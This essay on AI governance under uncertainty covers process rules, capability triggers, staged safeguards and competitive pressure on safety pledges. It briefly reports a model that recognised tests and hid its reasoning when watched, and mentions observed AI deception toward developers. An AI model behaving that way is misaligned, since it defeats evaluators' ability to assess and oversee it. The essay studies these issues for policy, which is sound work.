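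Casper and colleagues would require more proof for substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, than for process rules, which limit how they do it, such as requirements to register large models or report incidents. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules because these impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States and Britain one each.

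Both sides want more testing and disclosure now, but they disagree about expensive rules. The worked example suggests how to set a standard of proof for those rules. Its 29% threshold for building is the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it prevents (20/70). For a reporting duty that cost 1 unit and prevented 10 units of harm, a probability of 10% would be enough. Demanding 95% certainty makes sense only if the safeguard costs almost as much as the harm it would prevent.

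### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI risk has no record of similar past events and no precise model for deriving a probability, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

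A government has to decide whether to build even when the probabilities are missing. If it cares about the losses in the worked example and declines to build, it is acting as if the probability were below 29%, whether or not it names a number.

Their argument that a safeguard could make matters worse is harder to answer. Restricting who may build powerful AI could help contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the same restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If this did another 20 units of harm in the low-ceiling world, the probability of a high ceiling needed to justify building the safeguard would rise from 29% to 44%. The planner in the example, who puts the probability of a high ceiling at 40%, would then decide not to build it.

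Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty and to build resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They distinguish uncertainty that research can remove from uncertainty about how events will unfold. In early 2025 astronomers estimated a 2% chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show whether the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, is real. The physical limit on AI capability is also a fixed fact, but unlike tracking an asteroid, looking for that limit by building stronger AI is dangerous.

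Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. The two also cautiously favour open models and more competition, but accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course.

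Narayanan and Kapoor's position has not changed much in 2026. In a May essay listed in *At a glance*, they ask whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention and urge readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". That month they also wrote a piece with Bommasani on the importance of independent evaluation. Both came out before the July attack on Hugging Face. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

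When Anthropic later published a chart showing how much of its research AI now leads, Narayanan denied that it implied an intelligence explosion, arguing that handing tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. But he thinks fully automated self-improvement could cause people to lose control of AI, and he called it a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or harm. Before fully automated self-improvement could serve as a trigger, someone would still have to define it, decide who measures it and specify the response.

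### How if-then commitments work

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer decides how it will respond before the evidence arrives. If a model has a stated capability, stated protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it this way in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest from governments and industry leaders.

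In his main example, the trigger is a model that could give a malicious person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests "substantial" might mean more than 10%, for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting advice on such weapons, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or keep the model.

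Nobody can test the trigger directly, because the experiment would require people to make the weapon. Evaluators could ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. They usually give the model an easier test, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails the easy test is probably far from the trigger, but passing doesn't show that a model is close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that makes the protections compulsory when tests show the dangerous capability is near.

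Someone also has to check that the developer ran the tests properly and kept its commitments. Karnofsky expected company boards to do some of this at first, followed by outside auditors and eventually regulators. He thought that in about two years the practices might be mature enough to write into regulations. Slightly more than two years later, OpenAI has only just signed contracts with its outside assessors, and the White House accord is voluntary.

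If-then commitments suit dangers that arrive with a recognisable capability. Karnofsky accepts that they are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. In Kokotajlo's example of an economy that gradually becomes too dependent on AI to slow down, there may be no single capability to test for.

### Why triggers depend on capability instead of the ceiling

A trigger has to be something an evaluator can measure on a given day. Nobody can measure the ceiling on AI capability, and a slowdown is hard to notice until capability is about a third of the way to that ceiling.

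A capability trigger also allows people who disagree about the ceiling on AI capability to sign the same agreement without first persuading each other. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous soon expects the trigger to bring the protections into force soon. Someone who expects a low ceiling thinks the trigger will never be reached, so the parties will pay for little more than the tests.

But a capability trigger gives only as much warning as its buffer allows, so a safeguard that takes a long time to build needs a very large buffer. The table shows how far below the dangerous level a trigger would have to fire if task horizons doubled every four months.

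| Prepared action | Time needed | Task horizon at which the trigger must fire |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses training | A week | 96% of the dangerous level |
| A company that has prepared moves to Security Level 5 | 6 months | About a third |
| A law as quick as New York's takes effect | 22 months | About 1/45 |
| Governments build a verification system | 6 years | About 1/260,000 |

Suppose AI became dangerous once it could complete tasks that take a person a working year. The trigger for the verification system would then have to fire when AI could complete tasks that take a person about half a minute, roughly what GPT-3.5 could manage in 2022. Few governments would have accepted that as a reason to start negotiating a treaty. Even the six-month action needs a threefold buffer, which is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, where the upper bound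 was more than six times the lower bound. Capability triggers can therefore work for quick measures, but governments would have to start the slowest ones on some other basis.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection. According to the subtitle of one essay they list, no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, a trigger based on capability could fire years before any harm was close, which would be an advantage for a safeguard that is slow to build.

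### The record of the triggers so far

OpenAI has the most thoroughly tested trigger. In 2024 its safety framework allowed the company to continue developing a model only if safeguards had reduced the risk to "high", the level below "critical", or lower. The Carnegie Endowment article describes the critical level as a trigger for pausing development. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cyber capability.

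OpenAI had already delayed its largest training run by then. It began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, but restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It is unclear how much of this the threshold caused, because the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI another strong reason to act.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An if-then commitment needs a rule for inconclusive tests. If they count as passes, a model that is good at recognising tests may never set off the trigger.

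The trigger may also have fired late. After the July attack, Platformer asked in *A big week for AI denialism* whether the model involved already met OpenAI's Critical standard, and OpenAI did not reply that day. If the model met the standard, OpenAI took about seven weeks to announce that one of its models had crossed the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its trigger altogether, dropping a pledge to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as explaining that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Nine months later, Anthropic put off training its next flagship model anyway, so it evidently did not need a binding rule to make it pause. But a pledge is meant to let other people rely on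 a company's behaviour, and they can't do that if the company can withdraw the pledge when it becomes burdensome.

### Missed triggers and false alarms

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' goals. The post argues that models have already met, or nearly met, every one. Since nobody knows which protections are adequate, it concludes that companies should pause.

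It is easy to choose a trigger with hindsight, and the post's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Deception may have been a bad trigger, because someone writing in 2020 might have assumed that a deceptive AI would also be powerful enough to do great harm, but researchers have seen deception in systems too weak for that. Still, the post does show that when nobody writes the trigger down, people get used to each warning sign before they agree on what it means, and then start looking for a worse one.

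Triggers can also fire when there is no danger. A model may pass a test because it memorised similar problems during training, without having the ability the test is meant to detect. A larger buffer leads to more of these false alarms but fewer missed dangers.

In the worked example, a more cautious trigger that cut the rate of missed high ceilings from 20% to 10% would reduce the expected loss by 0.4 × 0.1 × 50 = 2 units. Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds 0.6 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.12 units. The more cautious trigger is therefore worthwhile if it raises the false-alarm rate, already 30%, by less than about 17 points. This calculation leaves out the damage to the trigger's reputation. After two or three false alarms, people may ignore the next one, and companies that lost money by responding will want to remove the trigger.

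### Credibility when companies compete

Qi's model shows why a company might break a promise to wait even if it would prefer everyone to wait. In it, two companies develop similar products that improve with time. The first to release takes more of the market, so each wants to release just before the other.

Suppose the first company to release gets 60% of the market, profits lose about 10% of their value for each year of delay, and each year of development closes about 63% of the remaining gap to the product's best possible quality. By Qi's formulas, a company with no rival would release after about 29 months, at 91% of the best possible quality. With a rival, it would release after about nine months, at 51%.

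In this model, voluntary commitments can restrain companies if everyone can see the commitments and detect a breach. A minimum quality standard works better because it directly prevents early release. Requiring companies to wait after they announce that a product is finished makes matters worse, because they announce earlier and stop improving the product while they wait.

Qi describes the paper as preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed. It also assumes that a better product always does less harm. That may be true of a buggy chatbot, but a more capable model can be more dangerous even after extensive testing. The result on waiting periods is especially doubtful for AI, since outside experts could use the wait to find problems and have the company fix them. The point about detection is more robust, because no company will keep an expensive promise for long if it can't tell whether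 its rivals are keeping theirs.

Karnofsky expected this problem and suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop following its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI can now relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing its position to a careless one. But if every company has one, the least careful of the leading companies can release all the others from their commitments.

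### Paying for the slowest parts first

A *staged commitment* avoids some of these difficulties because work begins before the trigger fires. In the two-world example, the safeguard costs 20 units. Suppose the planner can spend 5 now on the parts that take longest and postpone the other 15 until the imperfect signal arrives. The planner then finishes the safeguard if the signal is high and drops it if the signal is low.

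| What happens | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| High ceiling, high reading: finish | 0.32 | 50 |
| High ceiling, low reading: drop | 0.08 | 105 |
| Low ceiling, high reading: finish | 0.18 | 20 |
| Low ceiling, low reading: drop | 0.42 | 5 |

The expected loss is 16 + 8.4 + 3.6 + 2.1 = 30.1, compared with 32 for building everything now and 27.6 + 16*q* for waiting for the signal, where *q* is the chance that a safeguard started after the signal would be too late.

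| Chance that a late start misses the deadline | Build now | Wait | Pay 5 now and decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 27.6 | 30.1 |
| 10% | 32 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 20% | 32 | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| 50% | 32 | 35.6 | 30.1 |

If lateness were impossible, staging would cost 2.5 units more than waiting on average, because half of all readings are low and the planner then loses the 5 units already spent. Staging beats waiting once 16*q* is more than 2.5, or *q* is above about 0.16. Without the staged option, the planner should wait if *q* is below 0.275 and build immediately if it is higher. With that option available, the planner should stage instead whenever *q* is above about 0.16.

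These figures assume that paying 5 now removes the risk of lateness. If the staged safeguard could still be late, staging would be better than building now only if the chance of lateness were below about 12%. The first stage therefore has to include the work that money can't speed up later, which is easier to arrange for secure data centres than for a treaty.

The first stage must also cost no more than 8.8 of the 20 units. If it cost more, so little would remain to pay that the planner should finish the safeguard even after a low reading, so the signal would not affect the decision. The signal also makes no difference if the harms are ten times as large, just as it made none without staging.

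Spending the 5 units also makes finishing more attractive, because only 15 remain. The planner should now finish if the probability of a high ceiling is above 21%, instead of 29%. This reasoning is correct as long as the planner counts only the costs still to come, though critics may call it throwing good money after bad.

Evidence about the limits of AI capability is more useful in a staged commitment than in most if-then commitments. It arrives too slowly and is too unclear to trigger an urgent response, but a government can use it to decide whether to keep funding a safeguard that is already on schedule. If capability levels off, the government can stop after the first stage.

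### A model of piloting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses a similar choice for firms adopting AI. A firm can install an AI system throughout its business, run a small pilot or wait. A full installation starts earning money immediately, but the firm may have to rebuild the system to benefit from better models. A pilot earns nothing by itself, but it teaches the firm how to use AI, which makes a later installation more profitable. A firm that piloted or waited can still decide against installing anything after seeing how AI has developed.

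A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm expects to learn is worth more than the pilot costs. In one of Tewari's illustrations, the firm expects AI to become 80% better, but a system installed now would capture only a fifth of the improvement. The pilot is then worth 0.117 units, waiting 0.014 and full installation −0.098. If the system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, installing it now would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

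Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay a full commitment while experimenting more. The same could apply to safeguards that go out of date. A law with a fixed threshold for computing power benefits little from what people learn later, but an inspection agency can use that knowledge to revise its tests.

Tewari's model is about commercial profit, and Tewari works for an investment firm that may own companies affected by its conclusions. The model also includes no catastrophe or deadline, so its firms lose far less by waiting than a government might by acting late. But Tewari's warning about indecision still applies to governments. Tewari wants every pilot to have a rule, fixed in advance, for when to expand it and when to abandon it. Without one, a pilot can become a permanent expense that never leads to a decision.

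### Building the means to slow down

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools that would make a slowdown possible. The proposal is staged, since governments and companies could now develop ways to verify a pause and decide later whether to have one. People who expect AI to level off soon could support the first stage as a modest precaution in case they are wrong, and those who already want a joint pause need the tools anyway.

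In September Dario Amodei went further and proposed deliberately slowing AI's improvement. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) summarises his aim as giving safety research and independent evaluation time to catch up. The column reports considerable disagreement about whether this is practical, but argues that most businesses would lose little. It cites research finding that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025, so companies have much existing capability still to use.

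If the column is right, a slowdown that turned out to be unnecessary would waste less than its opponents fear, so less proof is needed to justify one. But the argument covers only businesses that use AI. It leaves out the medical discoveries that more capable models might bring, and the investors who have paid for data centres expecting rapid progress.

Amodei also proposed that AI companies accept *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company and see systems before the public does. They mainly provide information, so the worked example can be used to estimate their value. If they reduced the signal's miss rate from 20% to 10% and its false-alarm rate from 30% to 20%, the expected loss from the staged plan would fall from 30.1 to 27, so they would be worth up to 3.1 units to a planner.

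Evaluators are worth that much only if they study the question the planner needs to answer. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI could reveal a present danger, but it will provide little evidence about the ceiling on AI capability. To study that ceiling, evaluators would need the data on research progress that Chan and colleagues want companies to report. Evaluators could also check whether a company was keeping its promises, which would give its rivals some of the assurance that Qi's model requires.

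### Options that nobody uses, or uses badly

In the calculation for staging, the planner always finishes the safeguard after a high reading. A real government might hesitate because the economy had come to depend on AI or a new leader disliked the plan. If the chance of this is above about 13%, the staged plan has a higher expected loss than building everything now. People who distrust future governments therefore have a reason to build sooner, even if they agree with everyone else about the ceiling.

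The tools could also encourage recklessness. A company that believes it can stop at any moment may keep going longer, much as the firms in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model take one more step after each step without a disaster. If the tools work less well than expected, the company will have gone further into danger than it would have without them.

A system that can detect and stop unauthorised training could also let a few states or companies keep powerful AI for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrated power applies most strongly here, because this harm could occur even if AI capability had a low ceiling and the system had never been necessary. Governments could write limits on the system's use into the first stage and give several countries a share in running it. But a later government could still abandon those limits after the system was built, as Anthropic abandoned its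 pledge.
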